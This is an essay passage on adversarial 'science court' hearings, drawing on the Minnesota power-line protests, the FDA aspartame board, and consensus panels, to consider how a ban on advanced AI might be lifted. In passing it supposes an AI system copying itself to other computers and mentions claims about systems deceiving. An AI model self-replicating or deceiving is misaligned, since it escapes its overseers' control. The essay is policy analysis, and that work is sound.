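*Chronology of Power Line Controversy* (Helland 1978), a record prepared for a committee of the Minnesota House of Representatives, gives the dates on which each side accepted or refused proposals for a science court. The cooperatives had nearly won by the time serious bargaining began. The state supreme court unanimously upheld their permits on 30 September 1977, and construction in Minnesota began on 1 November. On 19 November, groups opposing the line told Perpich that they would support a science court without insisting on a halt to construction. The cooperatives rejected the idea on 30 November and suggested that the state appoint a "scientific advisory committee" instead.

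In December the two sides reversed positions. On the 19th Perpich announced that the cooperatives had agreed to a science court. On the 20th opponents meeting in the town of Lowry decided to support one only if construction stopped. The governor's office still called a meeting for 17 January 1978 to begin choosing the case managers. It invited the cooperatives' officials and the opponents who had earlier agreed to take part without a halt to construction, but the opponents stayed away. By then Perpich had authorised sending up to 175 state troopers to one county to control the protests.

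The halt to construction mattered so much because delay was expensive. In a public debate that Minnesota Public Radio (1978) recorded in February, the cooperatives' side said they had let contracts worth more than $650 million, and that each day's delay beyond 1 November 1978 would cost $219,000. For the farmers, a court that sat during construction would report on a line that was already finished. Alice Tripp, one of the protesting farmers, wrote in *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp, 1980) that, as the farmers saw the terms, the court would have no legal power and they would have to stop protesting while it worked. In January 1978 the cooperatives promised to correct any hazard that came to light, even if that meant dismantling the line, but the farmers had some reason to doubt this. Tripp thought the money already spent on equipment had persuaded officials and judges not to stop the project,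 and dismantling a completed line would have meant writing off far more.

Besides a halt, the farmers' final terms called for the court to consider the need for the line, other possible routes, its effects on farming, and the use of eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public purposes. They also wanted the governor, rather than scientists, to be the judge. Perpich refused to widen the hearing or to judge it, and the proposal failed in the spring of 1978. The line went into service in August 1979. MinnPost reports that opponents toppled sixteen towers between 1978 and 1983.

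### Casper and Wellstone against Kantrowitz

Wellstone and the physicist Barry Casper interviewed the protesters and published their account in August 1978. They concluded that the farmers had always objected mainly to sacrificing their land, without their consent, for a social need they doubted existed. Health became prominent partly because environmental impact statements and similar procedures gave the farmers a place to raise it, and partly because uncertain dangers "make good organizing issues". A science court would therefore have dealt only with what the farmers considered side issues. Casper and Wellstone wanted a much broader adversarial forum for disputes about technology.

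Kantrowitz replied that a broader forum was possible as long as the science court handled only the factual part. He thought Minnesota had not tested the procedure, because no hearing took place. The governor lacked the power to make people take part.

Neither reading came from a neutral observer. Casper had criticised the science court in print in 1976, before the Minnesota dispute reached Perpich, and later ran for lieutenant governor alongside Tripp on a platform focused on the power line. They won 20 per cent of the Democratic primary vote. The February debate nevertheless supports Casper's account of what the farmers wanted. George Crocker had fifteen minutes to argue against the line. He talked about who controls the energy supply, pollution from coal plants, solar and wind power, and the behaviour of the state troopers, but not about whether the line's electric fields made people ill.

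Kantrowitz was right, though, that a hearing nobody held is no evidence of how well such hearings find facts. He could also have partly answered the farmers by pointing out that whether Minnesota needed the line was partly a factual question, but nobody seems to have told them this. The cooperatives said that demand was growing by 7 to 10 per cent a year, which would double it in seven to ten years. The farmers didn't think they were using that much more electricity. A science court could have examined the forecast within its rules, and a finding that demand was growing slowly would have mattered more to the farmers than one about ozone. But the governor's staff had decided in advance which question was the scientific one, and chose one the farmers cared less about.

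A hearing might also have cleared up some confusion about the line's health effects. The cooperatives' speakers complained that their opponents relied on research into alternating current, while this line would carry direct current. Becker and Marino's revised claim, for instance, concerned a 765-kilovolt alternating-current line in New York. If a referee had asked the Minnesota protesters to write down their factual claims, as Mazur had asked Becker and Marino to do, the protesters would have had to say which kind of line they meant and find evidence about it.

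Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded that a science court could be valuable when scientists disagree about a narrow regulatory matter, but not once the controversy has reached the general public. Banks knew the Minnesota case well, having written the state health department's study of high-voltage lines. By this standard, it is too late for a science court on advanced AI, which is already a public controversy. But the Minnesota court failed because either side could refuse to take part. If a ban prevented developers from switching on a system without a favourable ruling, they would have to attend, though the system's opponents could still refuse, as the Minnesota farmers did.

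### A fusion review and a threatened hearing

When critics said Minnesota showed that the whole idea of science courts had failed, Kantrowitz pointed to two successes. One was the federal energy agency's review of fusion reactors in the spring of 1977. This review deserves more attention than it has had because the reviewers had to assess machines that nobody had yet built, a problem much like judging a new AI system.

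The agency wanted to know which of eleven unconventional designs deserved faster research. Each design's advocates, most of whom had helped develop it, defended its physics and engineering, while critics tried to find its crucial weaknesses. A panel of plasma physicists, reactor specialists and a representative of the electricity industry then scored each design on how far they trusted its physics, how likely they thought engineers were to develop the technology it needed, and how desirable the finished reactor would be. Many of the panel's members worked in the field under dispute, unlike the judges in the 1976 plan.

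James Decker, who chaired the committee that organised the review, was generally pleased with it. He told Physics Today that the participants had behaved more like scientists than lawyers, and that critics sometimes came to support a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. He also said that some critics had not understood their role or had taken it less seriously than others. Both may have happened because the critics were assigned their role, like the devil's advocates in the experiments on group decisions. People with no stake in winning find it easier to concede, but also easier to stop looking for flaws. The agency chose this procedure because it expected ordinary peer review to take too long. It did not use both methods on the same designs, so the review can't show which one gives more accurate judgments of reactors.

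Kantrowitz's other success was a science court that was proposed but never held. In early 1977 John Bailar, who edited the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, proposed a science court on whether doctors should routinely X-ray women for breast cancer. The main worry was about women under 50, for whom the radiation might do more harm than early detection did good. Bailar reported that "the very possibility" of a science court was enough to make the relevant medical societies agree on guidelines. He was well placed to know, but he was judging the effect of his own proposal. The societies also had another reason to settle their position, because the National Institutes of Health convened a consensus panel on breast cancer screening in September 1977.

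Kantrowitz thought the energy agency had succeeded where Perpich failed because it could impose the procedure. The agency paid for the research, and a scientist who refused to defend a reactor design could expect to lose funding for it.

### Trials at universities

Mazur arranged an exchange of letters between Becker and Marino and their opponents, which covered the written stage of the 1976 plan. The two sides had opposed each other since 1974 and had testified at the same regulatory hearings, but they had had almost no direct contact. The exchange produced a more testable claim and also exposed a misunderstanding. Becker and Marino believed that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not have any biological effect, but when Mazur asked him, he said he did not hold that view.

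None of the experts who thought the line safe would go on to a debate, and Mazur and colleagues quote their reasons. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science". Another said that a hearing might give Marino's arguments undeserved scientific credibility. A third worried that an untried court might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences, which had already considered the matter. Like the Minnesota cooperatives, which asked for an advisory committee instead of a science court, this expert preferred to rely on panels while his side was ahead. This suggests that the side that was ahead expected less trouble from a panel than from a science court, though it doesn't mean that panels favour whoever is ahead.

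Kantrowitz took the idea further in a few hearings at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Dartmouth College. They dealt with missile defence and with Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where buried industrial chemicals had leaked. The discussion of Love Canal was limited to whether the chemicals had caused illness among people living nearby, and excluded what the government should do for them. Mazur says that the participants, speaking in front of students, professors and members of the public, behaved as they would in a college seminar.

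Mandel (1986), in *Star Wars*, describes one Dartmouth hearing, held on 24 May 1985. President Reagan wanted a space-based defence that could shoot down Soviet missiles. Edward Gerry, who belonged to a team advising Reagan on the technology, argued for it, and the physicist Richard Garwin argued against it. They spent the morning looking for statements that both could accept and found fifteen. Kantrowitz was "absolutely flabbergasted" and slightly embarrassed, because the public session was that afternoon and they had almost nothing left to argue about.

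Some of the fifteen statements were more useful than others. The two men agreed that no defence could work if an enemy could park explosive mines in space within lethal range of the defence's satellites. This is a real constraint, because anyone who builds such a defence must be able to keep other countries' spacecraft at a distance. They also agreed that the research programme was exploring possible solutions to every countermeasure critics had raised in public, which Garwin could accept without believing that any of the solutions would work.

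### Mazur's four lessons

In 1993 Mazur drew four lessons from these trials. The first was that separating questions of fact from questions of policy had never been a serious problem, at Love Canal or anywhere else.

He also found that opposing experts disagreed less than they or anyone else had thought. They often misread each other's position, and some disputes disappeared when one side made a claim less extreme or more specific. Fifteen agreed statements on missile defence are good evidence of this. But experts agree more easily on mild statements, so the number of agreed statements is a poor measure of how much of the dispute they cover. As far as Mandel reports, Garwin and Gerry did not agree on whether the defence would work.

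Third, Mazur noticed that the few disputes left at the end were always ones nobody could settle, usually because the data didn't exist. He concluded, to his surprise, that a science court could do without judges if they would only report that a question had no answer yet. A referee could help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about, without ruling on the disagreements.

Weisberg's *Scientists in SDI Debate Look for Middle Ground* reports a similar attempt, a public meeting in Santa Fe where a mediator helped two physicists with opposite views on defence spending discuss missile defence. They too found that their views were closer than they had expected. But they agreed that the programme was getting too much money, which is a judgement about policy. A mediator looking for common ground has no reason to exclude such a statement, whereas the 1976 rules would have required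 it to be struck out.

Mazur's argument for dropping the judges has two weaknesses. No judge ruled on any dispute in his own exchange, so he was only assuming that judges would see the lack of data as clearly as he did. The argument also requires both sides to admit that the data are missing. Two professors at a seminar may find this easy to admit, but a company that must keep its system switched off until somebody shows it to be safe would lose by admitting it. The company would therefore insist that its evidence was sufficient, and somebody else would have to decide whether it was.

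Minnesota had a ruling of this kind, but with the burden of proof reversed. By Tripp's account, the state health department could not assure people that the power line was safe, but thought too little was known about the hazards to justify stopping construction. Construction therefore continued, though the same report would have stopped it if a ban had been in place.

Mazur's last lesson was that the side losing the policy fight always wanted a hearing, because it had something to gain, while the winning side had to be prodded into one, because its position could only get worse. He concluded that these controversies were mainly political and only secondarily about scientific knowledge.

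The Minnesota case fits this lesson only in part. In November 1977 the farmers, who had lost in court, wanted a hearing and the cooperatives didn't. A month later the farmers refused one, though they were still the losing side. They had wanted a hearing only as long as it might stop the line, and the cooperatives became willing once they could keep building during it. Each side's interest in a science court thus depended on what would happen during the hearing. Under a ban on general autonomous AI, the system would stay off until the judges ruled, so the developer would want a quick hearing and its opponents would have good reason to prefer a slow one or none.

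### Can the facts be separated?

The physicist Earl Callen objected in September 1976 that facts are harder to separate from other issues than the task force assumed. Casper made the more specific criticism the same year that somebody has to choose which questions the court will answer, and that this choice depends on political and moral judgements. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin was among those who took up the objection.

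Mazur conceded that all human discourse contains values of some kind, but he called this objection "a red herring". His concern was the narrower one that people who favour different policies tend to arrive at different "facts". In his view, a referee only has to remove those blatant preferences from the statements. Values that both sides share, or that are too subtle to affect a practical decision, can stay without doing harm.

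His trials are good evidence against Callen's objection, because experts who disliked each other's politics repeatedly managed to write statements that evidence could support or refute. The trials don't resolve Casper's objection, because in each one the organiser had already chosen the question and the participants were willing to discuss it. In Minnesota, the participants weren't willing. The health question could be completely separated from policy, but by separating it the governor left out the land, the route and the need for the line.

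Values can also enter a factual finding through the standard of evidence, as an example from Mazur and colleagues shows. By convention, scientists call a result significant if they would get one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time when there was no real effect. Suppose a study finds more colon cancer in people exposed to radiation, but a result at least that strong would occur 6 per cent of the time if radiation had no effect. A court that had agreed to test for a "significant" increase would have to rule that the study had not found one, although the study still suggests that radiation causes cancer. Whether to prefer a missed cancer risk or a false alarm is a policy question, and a court that applies the 5 per cent rule settles it without saying so. This choice seems too important to count as one of Mazur's subtle values. For an AI system, the people who set the tolerated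 level of risk would also have to say how sure the judges must be that the system meets it.

### False authority and the wish to win

Other critics feared the court's rulings would carry too much weight. The biologist Barry Commoner called the plan a serious attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science. Nelkin expected readers to treat the findings as definitive and overlook their qualifications. Others thought little-known scientists would be afraid to challenge a ruling, and those on the losing side would find it harder to get research money.

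Mazur's suggestion of dropping the judges would meet this objection by removing the rulings. His trials can't show whether the critics were right about what rulings would do. There is indirect evidence from Minnesota that official findings may have too little authority rather than too much. The state's Environmental Quality Board had concluded that the power line would not harm human health. According to the cooperatives, some 340 witnesses gave nearly 6,000 pages of testimony in the process. A panel of three judges and then the state supreme court had upheld the board's decisions. According to Minnesota Public Radio, a newspaper poll in April 1978 still found that 63 per cent of Minnesotans sided with the farmers. But the poll measured sympathy, and people can think a power line is harmless and still dislike how a company took the land for it.

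If a favourable ruling lifted a ban, it would have legal force, and the critics would have more reason to worry. The 1976 plan let any ruling lapse when new evidence arrived. That works well for a power line, because its owners can turn down the voltage, but it might not work for an AI system that had copied itself to other computers by then.

The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because it is designed to treat the parties fairly. Nelkin and others added that advocates care more about winning than about being right. The trials are encouraging on this point, because Garwin and Gerry spent a morning agreeing, and the critics of the fusion reactors conceded when shown good evidence.

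The transmission-line dispute suggests that the form of questioning matters. The presiding judges in New York's regulatory hearings found Marino "evasive and argumentative under cross-examination", a passage the Minnesota cooperatives quoted. But in Mazur's exchange of letters, Marino accepted criticism and improved his claims. Mazur later published the account jointly with Marino and Becker, so he may judge their cooperation too favorably, but the revised list of claims is plainly better than the first.

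In all these examples, the participants had little to lose by conceding a point, and nobody at Dartmouth stood to lose $219,000 a day. Mazur himself ended by recommending science courts for universities, where they educate students and clarify particular disputes, and advised against pushing them further for now.

### Hearings that flatter a weak case

The expert who feared lending credibility to Marino raised an objection that later events made more familiar. A hearing with two sides implies that both are worth hearing, which may mislead the public if nearly all the evidence supports one of them.

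In May 2005 the Kansas State Board of Education held public hearings on how schools should teach evolution. Religious conservatives held a six-to-four majority on the board and wanted evolution taught as a doubtful theory. The board's own committee of scientists and teachers had already rejected such changes, as had twelve outside reviewers. The board invited each side to send witnesses at the state's expense. Supporters of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer, sent about two dozen. Scientists boycotted the hearings, arguing that taking part would suggest a scientific controversy that didn't exist, and only a lawyer spoke for the mainstream view.

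In November 2005 the board adopted standards more critical of evolution. A newly elected board reversed them in February 2007. The boycott denied the hearings scientific respectability, but it also left the witnesses for intelligent design without a scientific opponent and didn't change the vote.

Kantrowitz would not have considered this hearing a science court. Elected politicians presided, and one of them announced at the start that evolution had been proved false. The 1976 plan required neutral judges with scientific training, who could have reported that one side had no real evidence. Scientists might well have attended a hearing with such judges, though some would still have worried about the first day's headlines.

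In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin, a former official in the US Department of Energy, proposed that a "red team" of scientists write a critique of a major climate assessment. A "blue team" would respond, and the exchange would continue in public until it was clear what each side could defend. Scott Pruitt, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency, liked the idea and talked of televising the debate. Many climate scientists replied that peer review already exposed their work to criticism, and that two equal teams would make a small minority look like half the profession. The White House stopped the plan before any exercise took place.

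In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, set up something like a red team, but no blue team. He chose five researchers who doubted mainstream assessments of the danger from climate change, including Koonin, and the department published their report in July. The Environmental Protection Agency cited it when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. More than 85 scientists organised themselves to write a reply of over 400 pages. In September the National Academies published a consensus report, which concluded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute.

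Wright disbanded the group that autumn, after two environmental organisations sued. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, the same open-meetings law that had applied to the National Academy's committees in 1997. The agency repealed its finding the following month anyway, relying on its reading of the Clean Air Act rather than on the group's report.

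The 2025 version kept the critics from Koonin's original proposal but left out the opposing team and the public exchange, which would have tested the critics' claims. The official who picked the critics belonged to the administration that wanted to use their conclusions, a combination of powers that Kantrowitz had warned against. With AI, a government eager to lift a ban could similarly appoint a few friendly experts, publish their report and call it an adversarial review.

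Presenting two equal sides would mislead the public less about AI than about evolution, because experts are divided over how dangerous advanced systems may be. But they aren't divided over every claim. A critic might cite one odd conversation as evidence that a system is conscious and plotting, or a developer might say that a system can't deceive anyone because its instructions forbid it. The referee in the 1976 plan could strike out statements of policy but not unsupported claims. A court could require each side to file its evidence before a claim gets a public hearing, and could publish the claims that failed, with the reasons.

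## The aspartame board of inquiry, 1979 to 1981

In 1980 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three outside scientists hear opposing experts and rule on whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener later sold as NutraSweet, was safe. No US regulator has come closer to using a science court to judge a product. Aspartame's maker, G.D. Searle, couldn't sell it until the dispute was over, so the company had a strong reason to take part, unlike the electricity cooperatives in Minnesota.

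### How the dispute reached a board

FDA approved aspartame for dry foods, such as breakfast cereal and powdered drinks, in July 1974. According to FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), two parties objected. John Olney, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St Louis, had studied how certain amino acids, including one in aspartame, damage the brains of animals. James Turner was a lawyer who campaigned about chemicals in food. Both worried mainly about children. They gave up their right to a trial-like hearing before an administrative law judge in return for a board of independent scientists, a procedure FDA had never used. Searle agreed to keep aspartame off the market in the meantime.

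An FDA task force investigating Searle's animal research on several products then cast doubt on the evidence itself. *NutraSweet*, an investigation by the news agency UPI, quotes the task force's conclusion that FDA had "no basis" for relying on the company's data. Among other things, the task force charged that Searle had removed tumours from live animals. FDA suspended the approval in December 1975, and an audit of fifteen important aspartame studies followed. A consortium of university pathologists checked twelve of them and FDA staff checked three, which took more than two years. The auditors concluded that the studies were authentic and that their faults didn't undermine the results. This didn't satisfy everyone. In a letter to Senator Howard Metzenbaum in November 1987, Gross (1987) still listed carelessly run experiments and selective reporting.

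Until 1978 the objectors' case was about brain damage. That year, while preparing for the board, Olney went through aspartame studies in FDA's files. He counted twelve brain tumours among 320 rats fed aspartame and none among 120 rats that weren't, according to *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. FDA's Bureau of Foods disagreed with his reading, but the commissioner at the time added tumours to the agenda. The theory of advocacy would predict that an opponent who wants to win and can see the records will find new objections in them, as Olney did. But exposing the faults in how Searle worked took inspectors with access to its laboratories.

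### A hearing with little cross-examination

Searle, the objectors and the Bureau of Foods each nominated five scientists, and the FDA's acting commissioner chose one from each list. The bureau had nominated Walle Nauta, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who chaired the board. The objectors had nominated Peter Lampert, a pathologist at the University of California, San Diego, and Searle had nominated Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist at MIT. Parties that wanted aspartame approved had therefore nominated two of the three judges.

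The hearing ran from 30 January to 1 February 1980. Olney argued that aspartame might cause brain damage and brain tumours. Turner spoke only briefly. Searle and the bureau both argued that aspartame didn't cause either, so FDA's own staff were advocates on the manufacturer's side in a case that FDA's commissioner might ultimately have to decide. The rules barred those staff from discussing the case privately with the board or the commissioner.

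The regulations, with small later amendments, are in eCFR's *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* (1979). Under them, the proceeding is "a scientific inquiry rather than a legal trial". The rules of evidence don't apply, and nobody may interrupt a speaker or object to what they say. Only the board's members have a right to ask questions. After each speaker, every other participant may comment briefly and ask the board to pursue a point, but may question the speaker directly only if the chairman thinks it will help.

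Participants did ask each other some questions directly. When one of Olney's consultants said he suspected that some of the comparison rats had eaten aspartame, one of Searle's consultants asked whether he had any evidence. Olney's consultant had none, apart from an earlier FDA commissioner's criticism of Searle. The 1976 plan would have let the advocates cross-examine each other routinely. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, judges have no reason to choose questions that an honest witness is likely to fail, so the board may have lost little by asking most of the questions itself.

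The FDA's disclosure rules required more than the 1976 plan, which asked each side only for documents supporting its own statements. Each participant in an FDA board must hand over all factual documents on the issue in its main files, including unfavourable ones, or lose the right to take part. Internal deliberations and lawyers' papers are exempt. A hearing on an AI system would need a similar disclosure rule.

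In other ways the board followed the plan more loosely. Its members needed qualifications relevant to the dispute but didn't have to come from an adjacent field. The parties argued over three broad questions rather than exchanging lists of narrow factual statements before the hearing. The last question was whether FDA should allow aspartame in food, which Kantrowitz would have kept away from scientific judges. ACUS's *Hearing Procedures for the Resolution of Scientific Issues* (1985), a statement by a federal body that studies how agencies work, later advised FDA to separate the science from such questions as far as possible. The board's ruling also had legal force and, like an administrative law judge's, would stand unless the commissioner overturned it.

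### The ruling on brain damage

The board agreed with Searle and the bureau that aspartame would not add to the risk of brain damage. One of its two amino acids, phenylalanine, can cause severe intellectual disability if its level in a young child's blood stays very high. The board put the danger level at 100 micromoles per decilitre, or 50 for a pregnant woman, because the fetus's blood reaches twice her concentration. In one test, adults took a single dose of aspartame equal to the 99th percentile of expected daily consumption, and their phenylalanine level rose from 6 to 11. Reaching 50 took about six times that dose, equivalent to 600 sweetener tablets at one sitting.

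Olney's main concern was the other amino acid, aspartic acid, which adds to the effect of the flavouring monosodium glutamate. The board based its danger level on the infant mouse, the most sensitive animal tested, and again found that people would stay far below it. Olney wanted a further study of children who consumed the two substances together. The board thought the existing studies of infants and adults were enough, and the commissioner later agreed.

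To compare aspartame with ordinary food, the board used a witness's figure of 4,000 milligrams of phenylalanine in a four-ounce hamburger. The commissioner later corrected this to about 1,150 milligrams, but the margin was wide enough that the conclusion did not change.

### The ruling on tumours

Nobody could settle the tumour question by showing that people would eat too little aspartame to matter, because FDA treats an additive that causes cancer at any dose as unsafe. Both sides had to argue from a few tumours in rats. The most disputed study lasted two years and produced these results, with males and females added together:

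| Aspartame per day (grams per kilogram of body weight) | Rats with brain tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 118 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 4 of 76 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 1 of 80 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 5 of 80 | 6.3% |
| 6 to 8 | 2 of 77 | 2.6% |

Later examinations had added one tumour to Olney's count for the comparison group. The rats on aspartame still had more tumours, but the share with tumours didn't rise steadily with the dose. If aspartame had no effect, a gap at least this large between all the dosed rats and all the others would still occur about 9 per cent of the time.

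The board had three reasons for concern. It estimated from published studies that about 0.7 per cent of such rats develop brain tumours naturally, far below the rate in the dosed rats. When it combined the two lower-dose groups and the two higher-dose groups, the tumour rate seemed to rise with the dose, from 3.1 to 4.3 per cent. It also believed that two rats had died with tumours at only 8 and 16 weeks old.

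Searle's second study, which began exposure before birth, found no more tumours in dosed rats than in the comparison group. But the board called the 3.5 per cent tumour rate in the comparison rats "bizarre" and set the study aside. The board had no concerns about a third study, which tested a substance that aspartame breaks down into.

In October 1980 the board concluded that the evidence did not rule out an effect on brain tumours and seemed to suggest one. It withdrew the approval pending more animal tests. According to UPI, the vote was 3–0, so the scientist nominated by Searle and the one nominated by the bureau both voted against the side that chose them.

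### Why the commissioner reversed it

On the day of the ruling, Searle sued to stop FDA from delaying its final decision. That decision fell to Arthur Hull Hayes Jr., a pharmacologist who had been commissioner for less than three months. In July 1981 Hayes upheld the ruling on brain damage, reversed the one on tumours and approved aspartame.

Hayes disagreed with the board mainly over the natural rate of brain tumours in rats. He thought the board's figure of 0.7 per cent was too low, because the National Cancer Institute had found such tumours in 8 of 368 untreated rats from the same breeder, or 2.2 per cent, and the combined rate in Searle's three comparison groups was 2 per cent.

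The assumed natural tumour rate greatly affects how to interpret the study the board had set aside, in which 4 of 115 comparison rats had tumours. If the natural rate is 0.7 per cent, a group that size would have four or more rats with tumours about 1 per cent of the time, so something probably went wrong in the study. If the rate is 2 per cent, this would happen about 20 per cent of the time.

Hayes was plainly right on one point, that the rats said to have died at 8 and 16 weeks had died at about 69 and 76 weeks. Searle and the bureau found this mistake when they filed written objections to the board's ruling, which is another reason to show both sides a provisional ruling.

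The bureau also objected to combining the doses, since anyone who regroups data in enough ways will eventually find a pattern. Its own tests, which kept the doses separate, found no trend in males but an apparent one in females, which chance would produce only 2 to 4 per cent of the time. The trend in females depended on a single tumour, of a kind that usually begins in the embryo, in a rat that died at 12 weeks, having eaten aspartame for eight. Without that tumour, chance would produce the trend 13 to 15 per cent of the time. Hayes accepted the bureau's argument that aspartame probably hadn't caused the tumour. That is plausible, but leaving out a tumour after seeing the results carries some of the same risk as regrouping the doses.

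Hayes also cited evidence that the board had never seen, including a new Japanese study that found no increase in tumours in another strain of rat. He said the decision didn't depend on it, and acknowledged that the other participants hadn't commented on it. A science court would have reopened the hearing so that Olney could challenge the new evidence. If the parties had exchanged factual statements in advance, as in the 1976 plan, they would probably have discovered that their dispute depended on the natural tumour rate and brought their data on it to the hearing.

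### A divided panel of advisers

Hayes had a panel of advisers, mostly FDA scientists. GAO reports that five of them reviewed the tumour question, and that three of the five thought Searle's studies had not conclusively ruled out aspartame as a cause of brain tumours. UPI, which counts the advisers differently, quotes a memo in which the statistician Satya Dubey called the tumour data "worrisome" and declined to recommend approval.

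The statisticians objected that the studies were too small. They calculated that a study of this size had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 20 percentage points in the tumour rate, but only a 27.9 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 5 points. Searle would have needed 320 rats of each sex at each dose, instead of 40, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the smaller rise. Two other advisers replied that very high doses made up for the small numbers. The highest dose was 300 to 400 times the daily intake that the FDA then considered acceptable for people. Their reply is reasonable if a higher dose causes more tumours, but in the two-year study rats on the highest dose had fewer tumours than those on the lowest.

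Hayes told GAO in 1986 that nothing would ever happen if one waited for unanimity. GAO concluded that FDA had followed the required process, and it found no evidence that anyone had pressed Hayes to approve aspartame. It didn't assess whether the sweetener was safe, because it lacked the scientific expertise. Soon after GAO's report, UPI counted more than ten officials, including Hayes, who had worked on the aspartame review and later taken jobs linked to the industry. Those job moves support Kantrowitz's case for separating the power to state the facts from the power to decide, though they aren't evidence that Hayes misread the rat data.

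### "Reasonable certainty" and the grey area

In 1958 Congress told FDA not to approve a food additive if a fair evaluation of the data "fails to establish" that the proposed use will be safe. Searle therefore had the burden of showing that aspartame was safe. Scientists had told Congress that nobody can prove a chemical absolutely harmless, so FDA's regulations require only "a reasonable certainty" among competent scientists that an additive will do no harm when used as intended.

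FDA used the term "grey area" for evidence that establishes neither safety nor harm. An additive whose data fall there may need more testing, and its maker can't sell it in the meantime. In FDA's *Cyclamate* decision (1980), issued two weeks before the board's ruling, an earlier commissioner refused to approve another sweetener because nobody had shown it to be safe. Olney and Turner said that aspartame belonged in the grey area too, a position that didn't require them to say it caused cancer.

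The table shows what happens to a product under each burden of proof.

| What the judges conclude from the data | If the maker must show safety | If the regulator must show harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety established | Approve | Leave on sale |
| Grey area | Refuse | Leave on sale |
| Harm established | Refuse | Ban |

The board's conclusion on tumours belongs in the middle row, and Hayes's belongs in the top row. Under the law as it stood, the board's conclusion meant refusal. If the burden of proof had been reversed, aspartame could have been sold under either conclusion, so the disagreement between Hayes and the board would have made no difference to what people could buy.

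The importance of the burden of proof depends on how certain the judges have to be. Congress gave no percentages, but suppose that the maker had to show safety with "reasonable certainty", meaning 95 per cent, while a regulator who had to show harm needed only to show that it was more likely than not. A judge who saw a 20 per cent chance that aspartame caused tumours would then refuse it if the maker had the burden and allow it if the regulator did. The burden would decide every case in which she put the chance of harm between 5 and 50 per cent. If the maker also had to show only that safety was more likely than harm, the burden would almost never affect the decision.

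The "reasonable certainty" standard doesn't specify how many competent scientists must be certain. The board, Hayes and the advisers all applied the same burden of proof to the same data, apart from the late additions, but they disagreed about when the evidence stopped being inconclusive. Two of the three advisers who had doubts told GAO in 1986 that they wouldn't have approved aspartame, because the evidence showed neither that it was safe nor that it was unsafe. The third would probably have approved it.

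The standard also meant that once the board had put aspartame in the grey area, Hayes could approve it only by reaching a different conclusion about the science. The law didn't let him accept the board's findings and decide that a low-calorie sweetener was worth a small unresolved risk. A ban on general autonomous AI would create the same problem if the only way to lift it were a finding that a system was safe. Officials who wanted the system for other reasons would have to argue with the judges about the facts.

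That legislature would also have to expect many grey-area findings, since Mazur's hearings tended to end with questions nobody could yet answer. It should state in advance which further tests could move a system out of the grey area. The aspartame board asked for more animal tests, but Hayes approved the sweetener without ordering them.

### Was the board right?

Later research on people has mostly been reassuring about brain tumours. In 1996 Olney and colleagues suggested that aspartame might explain a rise in brain tumours in the United States, but the National Cancer Institute pointed out that the rise had begun in 1973, years before aspartame went on sale. In 2006 a study of almost half a million older Americans found no link between drinks containing aspartame and brain tumours. That year Italian researchers reported more lymphomas and leukaemias in rats fed aspartame, but food-safety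 agencies did not accept this as evidence of a risk to people.

In July 2023 two expert groups connected with the World Health Organization published their conclusions about aspartame on the same day. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", on limited evidence about liver cancer rather than brain tumours. A joint committee on food additives saw no reason to change the acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Even consensus panels can reach results that sound contradictory when they answer different questions. The cancer agency asks whether a substance could cause cancer at all, while the committee asks whether people are at risk from the amounts they consume. The agency also has a category for weak evidence of harm, whereas the committee judged the evidence too weak to change an existing limit.

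Hayes's conclusion about brain tumours has held up reasonably well. But the board had ruled only that Searle hadn't yet shown that aspartame didn't cause tumours, so the later evidence doesn't make its ruling wrong. Three of the five advisers who reviewed the same question had similar doubts. If aspartame is harmless, enforcing the ruling would have been a case of wrongful retention, keeping a safe sweetener off the market for some years. Nauta told GAO in 1986 that he did not believe aspartame caused cancer and saw no grounds for withdrawing approval, but he still thought the board had been right to want more proof. These views are consistent, because whether to approve a new additive and whether to withdraw an approved one are different questions.

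Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, judged the board less favourably. She thought it had brought scientific disagreements into the open but had given FDA little authority for a decision, and she preferred procedures that encourage experts to negotiate. Her example is an FDA review of sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe and sometimes fatal reactions in sensitive people. A panel of experts drafted a report, held a public meeting and then changed its mind, advising FDA to ban sulfites in some foods instead of relying on warning labels. FDA's partial ban met no serious opposition. But the sulfite panel started with reports of deaths, whereas the aspartame board had to interpret thirteen tumours in rats, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the procedure from the difficulty of the question.

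The aspartame case shows that opposing parties can agree on a board of scientists, and that those scientists may rule against the parties that nominated them, but it can't show that such boards are more accurate than panels. FDA held one more board of inquiry, in 1983, on the injectable contraceptive Depo-Provera, and that board also found the maker's evidence insufficient. Critics thought the boards cost too much for the advice they gave. ACUS blamed much of the expense and delay on poor management and recommended that FDA and other agencies experiment further with the boards. In the aspartame case, the hearing took three days and the ruling another eight months, while most of the seven years between the first approval and the last went to checking whether the company's data were reliable.

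## The record of consensus panels

Consensus panels have advised governments on many questions, whereas the aspartame board ruled on only one product, but the panels' record is hard to judge. Later evidence rarely settles the question a panel answered, and governments almost never put the same question to a rival procedure. A few cases can be checked because the facts became clearer or another body examined the same evidence.

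### How a panel reaches agreement

People who want an international panel on AI usually have in mind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it works. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists then picks authors for their expertise, while balancing regions, disciplines and institutions. The authors work in three groups to assess published research, and settle their differences by discussion instead of voting.

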